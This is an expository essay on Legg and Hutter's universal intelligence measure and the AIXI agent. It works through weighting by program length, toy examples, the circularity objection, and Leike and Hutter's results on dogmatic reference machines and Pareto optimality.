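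Critics objected that it is unrealistic to expect the universe to limit anyone's rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that, strictly speaking, rewards don't come from the universe. Some goal system has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for the agent, and that system can enforce the limit, for example by discounting. This is a fair answer for a theoretical definition, but the limit is awkward in practice because there is no way of knowing whether an arbitrary program stays within it. Legg and Veness (2011) dropped it for this reason when they built a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They used trials of a fixed length rather than return to geometric discounting, because discounting gives the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has probably learned the most.

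### Which environments belong to the set

E contains every environment that is computable and reward-summable. Legg and Hutter wanted the set to be as large as possible because they regard flexibility as one of the most important differences between people and many of the AI systems of the time. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

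The formula includes only computable environments. Most uncomputable ones have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test. Most would also be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. And there are uncountably many of them, too many to put in a numbered list. The weights can have a finite total only if no more than a countable number are above zero, so nearly all of the uncomputable environments would need a weight of zero.

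The restriction would matter if the real world were not computable. Legg and Hutter see no evidence of that, even in quantum physics. Quantum computers solve some problems faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer can solve the same problems given enough time. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process, one could try to rebuild the definition on a stronger model of computation. Even with the current definition, a high-scoring agent would probably still cope, because computable approximations would remain very accurate in a huge range of situations. Genewein and colleagues describe the assumption that the world is computable as widely accepted but not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve uncomputable physics.

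### Why simple environments count for more

E is infinite, so its members can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use the weights of the universal prior, which they extend from strings to environments. The computable environments can be numbered μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and K(μᵢ) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. K(μᵢ) therefore depends on how hard i is to describe, not on how large it is. For instance, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far larger than a random 100-bit number but has a much shorter description.

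The weights add up to at most 1 because no complete program on the reference machine is the beginning of another. If coin flips produced a program bit by bit, they would produce a given 3-bit program with probability 1/8 and a given 5-bit program with probability 1/32. A single run of flips can't produce two different complete programs, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Since every V lies between 0 and 1, so does Υ. Alexander and Hutter (2021) point out in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that the order of the environments doesn't affect the sum.

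Other weights would also give a finite sum. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Υ as the leading example of a family of weighted intelligence measures. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to argue for their choice of weights. They consider the ability to apply the razor part of intelligence, so they want the measure to reward agents that use it, at least on average.

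They illustrate the point with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note; otherwise the questioner keeps it. The questioner then does the same with the next note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will have noticed that yes is the better answer. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive by luck.

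The dim player does better in that environment, but the intelligent player scores higher in the weighted sum because the game without the gun has a shorter program. If the exception in round 13 adds 15 bits to the program, the version without it gets about 33,000 times as much weight.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, although intelligence is often described as the ability to deal with complexity, which might suggest that hard environments should count for more. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. An enormously complicated world could give the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. Its program would be long, but doing nothing would be a perfect strategy, so the world would be both complex and easy. Occam's razor concerns which description of the world is likely to be true, not how much of the world an agent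 needs to understand to collect its reward. The weights therefore have to depend on complexity to reward agents for using the razor correctly. Environments that give every agent the same reward don't distort the ranking, since they add the same amount to every score.

The argument convinces only those who accept Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the razor as a basis for the mathematics.

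### A sum with three environments

In general, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. A toy version with three environments shows how the sum behaves. Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, and the 10-bit environment is chess. A generalist does very well in the first environment, moderately in the second and badly at chess. A specialist plays perfect chess but gets no reward in the other two environments.

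| Environment | Weight | Generalist's V | Contribution | Specialist's V | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 bits (chess) | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | 0.128 | | 0.001 |

The generalist's total score is about 130 times the specialist's. If the generalist's score in the simplest environment fell from 0.9 to 0.89, its total would drop by more than perfect chess adds. The real gap would be far wider, because no ordinary programming language can express the rules of chess in 10 bits. If the rules took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 1 part in 10³⁰⁰.

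Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, which scores very low for this reason. A program that could only learn to predict endless 0s or endless 1s would score higher, because those sequences have much shorter programs than chess. Most people would rank Deep Blue above such a program. This mismatch arises only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also see that a row of 0s is likely to continue. The ranking also depends on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter note that if one chose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs, the same formula would measure chess ability.

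### Ranking simple agents

To check that the formula agrees with common sense, Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with four simpler agents:

- The random agent picks every action with equal probability.
- The table learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.
- The two-step learner does the same, but its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards.
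- The planner uses the two-step table to maximise the sum of the next two rewards, where the others consider only the next one.

Legg and Hutter rank the planner above the two-step learner, which they rank above the table learner. They rank the table learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue, but don't compare those two with each other. The table learner can exploit at least some pattern in a great many environments, while the random agent exploits none and Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns outside chess.

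Two small environments show how much more reward the better agents earn. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each cycle. It earns 2^(−k) in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. The first action, in cycle 1, has no predecessor and earns nothing, so an agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.5. The random agent changes its action half the time, so its expected total is 0.25.

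The table learner has no record of its previous action, so it can't learn the rule. It does worse than chance because, once a change of action has earned it a reward, its table favours the action it changed to. It then repeats that action about 95% of the time, which earns no reward. If it breaks ties with a coin flip, its expected total reward is about 0.18.

The two-step learner can find the pattern, but it has little time to do so because seven eighths of the available reward comes with the first three chances to change. Each reward also has a different size, so in a table that records exact rewards, no situation containing a recent reward appears twice. The advantage of a longer memory is clearer in a slower version. Suppose every change earns 0.001 for the first 1,000 chances and nothing after that. The random agent expects 0.5. A learner that needs 20 cycles to find the pattern and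 then follows it 95% of the time expects about 0.94.

The second environment is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, which earns nothing. At the top, it slides down regardless of which action it takes and earns 2^(−k). Always resting earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …, or about 0.06 in total. Climbing at every opportunity earns 0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.33, more than five times as much.

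An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs. If the table learner then "rests" at the top and slides down, it wrongly attributes the large reward to resting, because no observation indicates that it was at the top. The planner adds up two rewards at a time. In the first two cycles it compares 1/32 + 1/64 for resting with 0 + 1/4 for climbing, and it climbs once it has good estimates of these numbers.

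### How much of the ranking is proved

Only AIXI's place on the scale is certain. It has the highest possible score because it is defined to choose the actions that maximise this weighted sum. Deep Blue's very low score also follows from the formula, provided that it earns almost no reward outside chess.

Legg and Hutter argue informally for the order of the other agents. They write that the table learner beats the random agent in "almost all" environments and that the two-step learner beats the table learner "in general". The alternating environment is an exception to the first claim. An agent that wins in almost all environments can still score lower overall, because a few losses in very simple environments can outweigh countless wins in complex ones.

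A longer memory can also be a handicap. With ten possible observations and four actions, the table learner has 40 entries to fill, while the two-step learner's table of pairs has 1,600, even without the rewards. Where only the latest observation matters, the two-step learner eventually does as well, but it takes longer and loses reward in the meantime. The ranking is plausible, but the 2007 article doesn't prove it. Legg and Veness later wrote that the measure can be shown to order simple adaptive agents sensibly. For more complex agents, the 2007 article acknowledges that it is usually hard to establish which of two scores higher.

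Exact scores came much later, when Alexander and Hutter modified the formula to allow negative rewards. Each environment then has a mirror image in which every reward changes sign. They show that one can choose a reference machine on which an environment and its mirror image always have equally long programs. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its total is exactly 0. The random agent therefore scores 0, and so would a chess program that plays to win whether the environment rewards or punishes winning.

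Alexander and Pedersen say in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* that this was the first explicit calculation of the score for any computable agent. They also found a case where the score doesn't distinguish between two agents that seem clearly different. In their "Garden of Eden" environment, an agent gets a total of 1 if it never takes a forbidden action and 0 if it ever does. One agent has a 1% chance of taking the forbidden action each turn, and another has a 99% chance. The first has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred turns, while the second almost certainly fails on the first turn. Over infinitely many turns both are certain to fail, so both have an expected total of 0.

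With a specially built reference machine, the contributions of all other environments cancel, and the two agents have the same universal intelligence. Alexander and Pedersen address this by letting scores take infinitely small values. The problem would probably not appear on a less contrived machine, since the two agents would score differently in environments with a deadline. But it reveals a weakness in V, which counts only the final outcome and gives an agent no credit for failing later rather than sooner.

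### Where would a person score?

Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. A person should be able to see the pattern in an extremely simple environment and exploit it. Legg and Hutter find it hard to say how well people would do in complex environments, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and most computable environments are nothing like the world those senses evolved for. Good eyesight or a feel for other people's intentions is little help with a stream of arbitrary symbols.

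If people did score below a simple learning program, many readers would take this as evidence against the definition. Genewein and colleagues avoid the issue by defining AGI as a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They use the Legg–Hutter score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum on which machines can go far beyond people, and they say that this use is "not literal". They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad for comparisons with humans could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, or give such tasks more weight. AIXI would lose many of its optimality guarantees under a strict restriction.

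## The ideal agent AIXI and its link to the measure

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that nobody had yet defined the problem of AI precisely, and he offers AIXI as a definition. With unlimited time and memory, a computer could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but it couldn't drive a car that way, because someone would first have to state exactly what problem it should solve. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but Legg and Hutter derived that measure from AIXI, which raises the question of whether the result is circular.

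### From watching to acting

To get from Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts, Hutter began with an easier case in which the agent already knows its environment μ, including the probability of every response. The agent still has to work out which actions to take, just as a chess player who knows an opponent's whole strategy still has to find the moves that beat it.

The agent can find its best action by what Legg calls "a brute force search through all possible futures". It starts from the last cycle it cares about and works backwards. At its own turns it takes the maximum over its actions, because it will be free to choose the best one, and at the environment's turns it takes the expectation over all possible responses. Chess programs alternate in much the same way, but they usually assume the opponent will find the best reply. Hutter's agent doesn't assume this, so it can exploit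 the opponent's weaknesses if μ describes a weak opponent.

Control engineers call this backward calculation the Bellman equation. They usually assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant, whereas Hutter's version uses the whole history.

In 2000, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, dropped the assumption that the agent knows its environment. He replaced μ with a mixture of all computable environments, ξ (the Greek letter xi):

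ξ(x₁ … xₙ | a₁ … aₙ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x₁ … xₙ | a₁ … aₙ)

Here each x is an observation and its reward, each a is an action, and the sum runs over the environments ν. The sum extends the universal prior to environments that respond to actions. The name AIXI is "AI" plus "ξ".

In cycle t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max_(aₜ) Σ_(xₜ) max_(aₜ₊₁) Σ_(xₜ₊₁) … max_(aₘ) Σ_(xₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(xₜ … xₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

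The symbols are:

- h is the history before cycle t. In this version the agent moves first in each cycle, and the observation and reward xₜ follow its action aₜ.
- rₜ is the reward contained in xₜ, and m is the last cycle the agent plans for.
- Each max is a choice by the agent, and each Σ adds up the environment's possible responses.
- ξ(xₜ … xₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ) is the probability the mixture gives to those responses, given the history and the planned actions. Multiplying by it turns the sums into expectations.
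- "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

All of AIXI's learning happens in ξ, because conditioning on the history h updates the environments' weights by Bayes' rule. Environments that made the history unlikely then have less influence on the plan. The reference machine and the possible actions and observations still have to be chosen, but Hutter expects these choices to matter little. The main open choice is the planning horizon, m. In his thesis, Legg lets m grow without limit and discounts later rewards.

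### An example with two levers

Suppose there are only two candidate environments, A with a 2-bit program and B with a 3-bit program. In each cycle the agent pulls a left or a right lever and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so A starts out twice as probable as B.

| Environment | Probability at the start | Left pays | Right pays | Probability after left fails once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
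| A | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

At the start, the left lever has an expected reward of 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4, or about 0.58, compared with 0.42 for the right. If the agent has only one pull, it chooses the left lever.

Suppose the agent gets nothing. Environment A gave this result a probability of 1/4 and B gave it 3/4. The new weights are 1/4 × 1/4 = 2/32 for A and 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32 for B, so B is now more probable. The left lever's expected reward falls to 0.45 and the right lever's rises to 0.55. If the agent has another pull, it should switch to the right lever.

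With two pulls to go, the agent takes this possible switch into account before it starts. If it pulls left and wins, A's probability rises to 6/7 and a second pull on the left is worth 0.68. If it loses, a pull on the right is worth 0.55. Starting on the left is therefore worth 0.58 + 0.58 × 0.68 + 0.42 × 0.55, or about 1.21. The same calculation for starting on the right gives 1.04.

Planning in the mixture also makes the agent explore when it expects the information to increase its total reward. For example, with the same starting probabilities, one lever might always give a reward of 0.5, while the other always gives 1 in B and 0 in A. With one pull left, the safe lever is better because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 1/3 for the risky lever. With ten pulls left, the safe lever earns 5 in total. Trying the risky lever once gives a one in three chance of earning 10, and otherwise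 the agent goes back to the safe lever for nine pulls and earns 4.5. The average is 6.3, so AIXI would try the risky lever. The simple learners that Legg and Hutter ranked need a rule to act at random 10% of the time, but AIXI doesn't.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's values in separate environments. It's also the agent's value in one environment, the mixture ξ. To see why, write w(μ) for the weight 2^(−K(μ)) and R(h) for the total reward in a history h. The probability of h is π(h) · μ(h), where π(h) multiplies together the agent's probabilities for its actions and μ(h) multiplies together the environment's probabilities for its responses. For histories of any fixed length,

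Σ_μ w(μ) · Σ_h π(h) · μ(h) · R(h) = Σ_h π(h) · R(h) · Σ_μ w(μ) · μ(h)

The left side is the weighted sum of values. On the right side, the last sum is ξ(h), so the whole expression is the agent's expected reward in the mixture. Letting the histories grow longer gives

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

The step works because π(h) is the same in every environment. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so its actions can depend only on the history. In the first lever example, an agent that pulls left once has a weighted sum of 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 7/32. Its expected reward in the mixture is 7/12, and multiplying that by the total weight of 3/8 gives 7/32 again.

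Maximising Υ is therefore the same task as planning optimally in ξ, as AIXI does. The match is exact only after some adjustments. Legg removes the discounting and restricts AIXI to environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The measure and the mixture must also cover the same environments, and Hutter's original mixture includes some whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. With these changes, no agent can score higher than AIXI, and Legg notes that this limit applies to any future machine, however powerful its hardware and algorithms.

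AIXI scores highest only on average, so other agents can beat it in particular environments. For example, an agent that always pulls the right lever does better in environment B. AIXI has to learn the rules of any game from experience, so it would probably lose its first games of chess to Deep Blue.

### Hutter's order relation and Legg's measure

Hutter's 2000 paper already contained a way to rank agents, which he called an intelligence order relation. A policy p is at least as intelligent as a policy p′ if, after every possible history, p has at least as much expected future reward in the mixture ξ. AIXI ranks highest because it maximises this quantity.

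Hutter's relation is stricter than Υ and leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If one agent does better after some histories and worse after others, neither ranks above the other. Υ avoids this by comparing expected rewards only from the start, which gives each agent a single number. The relation also counts situations an agent would never get itself into. Suppose an agent acts exactly like AIXI, except that it would blunder after opening a certain door, which it never opens. This agent has the same universal intelligence as AIXI but ranks below it in the relation.

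Legg and Hutter say that Υ is derived from the order relation, which Hutter constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. In the preface to his thesis, Legg credits AIXI and the theorems about its optimality to Hutter. He describes the specific formulation of the measure as "of my own creation" and the result as another way of characterising Hutter's relation. He also claims the survey of intelligence definitions as his own work. So Hutter had the idea of ranking agents by expected reward in the mixture, and Legg turned it into a single score and connected it to what psychologists mean by intelligence.

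Hutter wrote in 2000 that he "firmly" believed his relation captured the intuitive meaning of intelligence. He also wrote that proving the relation reliable would show AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster.

### A trap that no general agent can avoid

AIXI has the highest possible average score, but that score could still be poor. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but Legg points out that this would be true even if all general agents typically performed badly. It is more informative to compare AIXI with an agent that knows its environment from the start.

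Solomonoff's method predicts sequences nearly as well as a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Hutter extended the proof of this to environments with actions, where AIXI's predictions of what follows its own actions also converge to the true probabilities. Good predictions don't guarantee good choices, however, as Hutter's "Heaven and Hell" example shows. An agent faces two unmarked doors and can never go back after choosing one. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and behind the other it receives nothing. An agent that chooses the wrong door will soon predict its future perfectly but will get no reward.

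No agent design can solve this problem. If two environments differ only in which door is the good one, an agent that opens the left door with probability p earns an average of p per cycle in one and 1 − p in the other. These averages add up to 1, so in at least one environment the agent earns no more than half of what an informed agent would earn.

Legg calls an agent self-optimising if it eventually catches up with the informed agent. Its expected future reward, as a share of the most that could still be available, must converge over time to the informed agent's share. Each agent's share is measured from its own history. An agent stuck in hell is doing as well as any agent could from there, but it isn't self-optimising, because the informed agent would be in heaven.

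Hutter proved that if any agent is self-optimising for a class of environments, the agent that plans using the mixture over that class is self-optimising for it too. This agent uses the AIXI equation with a mixture that contains only the environments in the class. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including both versions of the two doors. No agent is self-optimising for that class, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI. Hutter acknowledges in the 2003 paper that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimising in general.

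Legg and Hutter's 2007 article is less careful, reporting a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent could achieve this. Hutter's proof concerns a family of agents, each designed for a particular class of environments, whereas AIXI's design assumes only that its environment is computable.

### Legg's taxonomy of environments

Hutter's theorem is useful only for classes of environments in which some agent is self-optimising, and Hutter left open which classes these are. Legg takes up this question in Chapter 3 of his thesis. He sorts environments by how much of the history affects what happens next, then works out which classes are special cases of others.

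The central class is the ergodic Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, only the latest observation and the agent's action affect what comes next. It is ergodic if some way of acting lets the agent get from any observation to any other, without the observations repeating in a fixed cycle such as A, B, A, B. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake. Self-optimising agents exist for this class, as Legg proves in an appendix.

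| Class | What affects the next step | Example | Is there a self-optimising agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli scheme | Nothing earlier | A die that pays on a six | Yes, trivially |
| Bandit | The latest action | Several levers with unknown odds | Yes |
| Classification | The current case and the agent's answer | Naming a disease from a patient's measurements | Yes |
| Repeated game | The current match | Chess against an opponent who forgets each match | Yes |
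| Ergodic Markov decision process | The latest observation and action, with a way back from anywhere | Choosing which way a pebble moves round a ring of 20 cells | Yes |
| Markov decision process in general | The latest observation and action | The two doors | Not always |
| Partially observable process | A state that the agent sees imperfectly | The same pebble, seen correctly 61% of the time | Not always |

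Legg shows that several of these classes can be reformulated as ergodic Markov decision processes. If the last five steps matter, for instance, one can treat them as a single large observation. He turns repeated games into bandit problems by treating all the moves of a match as one pull of a lever.

In sequence prediction, no agent is self-optimising for every possible sequence, because for any predictor there is a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigned the lowest probability. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds if the sequence comes from a computable distribution. Legg expected the corresponding AIXI-style agent to succeed under the same condition, but in 2008 the best available bound covered only deterministic computable sequences and was exponentially weaker than Solomonoff's.

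Legg argues that the variety of these classes supports the claim that AIXI is superintelligent. The variety does show that planning in a mixture works for very different kinds of problem, but all of them give the agent many chances to recover or start again. In an endless series of chess matches, for example, an agent can lose the first billion and still be self-optimising.

The results also don't show how fast the agent learns. If a chess match has 40 moves with 30 options each, Legg's conversion produces a bandit with about 10⁵⁹ levers. Each lever fixes the moves in advance, so an opponent who varies the replies would require levers for plans that depend on those replies, and there are far more such plans than fixed sequences of moves.

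In some environments, every general agent must learn slowly. Legg imagines a row of N buttons, only one of which gives a reward. Specifying the right button takes about log₂ N bits, so with 1,024 buttons, describing the environment takes roughly 10 bits beyond a short fixed program. The agent can only try the buttons one by one, and makes about 512 wrong presses on average. For a sequence with a complexity of 10 bits, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared prediction error is about 3.5. Each further bit doubles the number of wrong presses but adds only 0.35 to Solomonoff's bound.

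Υ does take speed into account, since it counts every reward from the first cycle. An agent that acted at random for a billion cycles and then switched to a self-optimising method would still be self-optimising, but it would score badly in environments where most of the reward comes early. A convergence result therefore doesn't imply a high Υ score, or vice versa.

### Is the argument circular?

Hutter designed AIXI to maximise expected reward in a weighted mixture of environments. The measure of intelligence is expected reward in that same mixture, so AIXI necessarily scores highest. With other weights, some other agent would score highest. If A and B swapped weights in the first lever example, the best first move would be to pull the right-hand lever. AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that AIXI is intelligent in the ordinary sense or that the measure is a good one.

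Legg was aware of this problem. He writes that Hutter's order relation makes AIXI "the maximal agent by construction", and that calling such a relation a definition of intelligence requires examining what intelligence means. In his thesis, he therefore starts from existing definitions of intelligence instead, condenses them into the sentence about achieving goals, and turns that sentence into mathematics. If the sentence is right and each step is reasonable, AIXI's first place shows what the ordinary concept of intelligence implies.

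This answers part of the charge, because the older definitions support judging an agent by its success across many environments, independently of AIXI. But they don't define goals as sums of numerical rewards or require each extra bit of program length to halve an environment's weight. Legg says he borrowed such ideas "as necessary" from reinforcement learning, Solomonoff induction and the theory of AIXI. His best independent argument for the weights is that IQ tests reward the use of Occam's razor, but a general preference for simple patterns would also fit many other weightings.

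The convergence results are better evidence, because one can state and prove them without Υ. They show that planning in a mixture leads to near-optimal behaviour in many standard classes of problem. But they apply to agents designed for each class, and hold only in the long run.

Legg and Hutter report that some people made almost the opposite complaint, that the formula is obviously correct and everybody already knows it. They concede that it follows fairly directly if one accepts reinforcement learning as the most general description of AI and adds Occam's razor and some complexity theory, but they reply that somebody still had to argue that the formula describes intelligence. The concession also means that someone who rejects one of those starting points has little reason to be impressed that AIXI ranks first on the measure.

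Hutter suggests in the 2003 paper that an agent can reasonably be called optimal even if it is optimal by construction. When choosing among levers with unknown odds, statisticians traditionally assume that all odds are equally likely at the start and work out the strategy with the highest expected reward. Many people call that strategy optimal, although it is optimal only under the assumed prior. Hutter thinks AIXI may be called optimal in the same sense, with the universal prior in place of the uniform one. Theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows the environment then measure how much reward AIXI loses by not knowing it. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only as strong as the case for the universal prior.

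## Whether weighting by simplicity gives an objective scale

The case for the universal prior rests partly on its neutrality. Legg and Hutter list "unbiased" and "objective" among the properties of universal intelligence. They argue that an ordinary intelligence test reflects its designers' culture because somebody has to decide how much the verbal, logical and visual puzzles should count. In their own measure, they set the weights by program length. All the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so they regard computation as a fundamental concept rather than the product of one culture or species. They compare their measure with ten other tests and definitions, and give only theirs a "yes" for every property except practicality.

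Program length depends on the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple. They also thought that natural choices of machine would seldom change the order of their simple learners, but they proved neither claim.

### How a new machine changes the winner

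The invariance theorem keeps the change in each environment's weight within a constant factor, but such a factor can easily reorder agents. In the toy sum with three environments, the generalist scored 0.128 and the chess specialist 0.001. Now suppose a new reference machine runs chess if the first bit of its program is 1, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. It can still run everything the old one could, using programs one bit longer.

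| Environment | New length | New weight | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Second | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Chess | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.114 | 0.5 |

The specialist now scores more than four times as high as the generalist, although both agents behave exactly as before and no program length has changed by more than nine bits.

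Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that one can do this for any environment. In his construction, the one-bit program "1" runs the favoured environment, and every program for the old machine must be preceded by a long row of zeros. With 20 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than a millionth. An agent's universal intelligence is then half its reward in the favoured environment, plus a negligible remainder.

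### The dogmatic prior

AIXI uses the universal prior to choose its actions, so a bad reference machine can spoil the agent as well as the measure. Solomonoff's predictor has some protection, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to its error bound. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter examined whether AIXI has similar protection and described their results as "entirely negative".

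Their main construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy one likes, which serves as its dogma:

1. Choose a computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ of all environments for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts paying a reward of 0 and never stops.
3. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number. Every environment still has some weight, so ξ′ qualifies as a universal mixture.

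With ε = 0.01, the agent initially favors ν over ξ by odds of 100 to 1. As long as it obeys, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its experience never changes those odds. Disobeying is worth at most 1/101 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the agent would earn nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Obeying is worth the expected reward under ξ from following π, so the agent obeys if that is more than 0.01.

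Suppose the left lever really gives an average reward of 0.1 and the right one 0.9. An agent with this prior keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never tries the right lever, so it never finds out that the right lever is harmless. A predictor can't get stuck like this because it sees the next bit whatever it forecast, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

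Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while guessing at random would get half. AIXI does succeed at this game if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

A second construction, the indifference prior, leaves AIXI with no preference between actions. It requires an agent that counts rewards from only the first m steps. Suppose there are two possible actions, and every program on the new machine has to start with an m-bit key, with one bit for each step. Where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. Every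 policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on its rule for breaking ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

### Top and bottom scores on demand

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum on a different machine, even though it has the highest possible score on its own. The lowest score belongs to an agent that plans as carefully as AIXI but tries to minimise its reward. No program can compute that agent's policy, but a program can store its actions for the first k steps in a finite table. If k is large enough, discounting makes later rewards almost irrelevant, so the table is a computable policy with a score near the minimum. This policy can then serve as the dogma for a second machine. The version of AIXI built on the second machine copies the table, so it scores near the minimum on the first machine.

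One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. The new measure could give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently would score at least 0.99. Hibbard had already noticed in 2008 that another agent could outscore AIXI if the measure and AIXI used different machines.

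For any computable policy, one can choose a reference machine that brings the policy's score as close as desired to the maximum. The choice produces a "dogmatic" prior built around that policy, and the best agent under this prior acts almost exactly as the policy does. Under some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing is therefore almost as intelligent as possible by this measure.

These machines are contrived, but ordinary ones could cause a milder form of the same problem. In the example with two unmarked doors, "the left door is good" and "the right door is good" both have short programs, and the details of the machine determine which is shorter, so AIXI's one irreversible choice could depend on a difference of a bit or two in length.

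### Pareto optimality and the thesis's claims

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had already proved this of AIXI for any universal prior, so Pareto optimality had seemed to be a merit of AIXI that didn't depend on the reference machine.

Any rival that does better than π in some environment must choose a different action from π after some history. A "buddy environment" for π, as Leike and Hutter call it, replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would and 0 forever if it doesn't. In this environment, π does better than the rival, so no rival can do at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The environment's program has to contain only a finite history and one action, so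 it exists even if π itself is uncomputable.

Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that the ranking of any two deterministic agents that ever behave differently depends on the choice of reference machine. Each agent has a buddy environment in which it beats the other, and each of these environments gets half of the total weight under some reference machine.

The 2015 results affect several of the claims that Legg's thesis makes for AIXI or takes over from Hutter:

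| Claim | Status after 2015 |
|---|---|
| AIXI has the highest universal intelligence | True if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine |
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | True, but so is every other agent |
| Planning in a mixture is self-optimising wherever any agent can be | True of agents designed for a suitable class of environments, but no help to AIXI, whose class is too broad |
| AIXI's predictions become accurate | True for the actions it takes |

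Legg had presented AIXI's score as an upper limit on the intelligence of any future machine, but both the limit and AIXI itself depend on the choice of reference machine. He had also argued that AIXI should be called superintelligent because planning with a mixture of environments succeeds in so many classes of environment. For one of those classes, ergodic Markov decision processes, the guarantee of success still holds for an agent designed for that class, provided that it plans further and further ahead. But AIXI itself can keep pulling a poor lever or repeating a low-reward loop if its prior is dogmatic enough.

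According to Leike and Hutter, the underlying problem is that an agent that discounts the future has too little to gain from exploring for long, so its initial bias can last. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more. Averaged over time, the gap between the most reward BayesExp could expect from its current position and the reward it does expect shrinks to zero in every computable environment, on any reference machine. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI lacks this property. But BayesExp has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where its poor reward soon becomes the best available. Leike and Hutter leave open the question of what a good standard would be.

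### The No Free Lunch theorem

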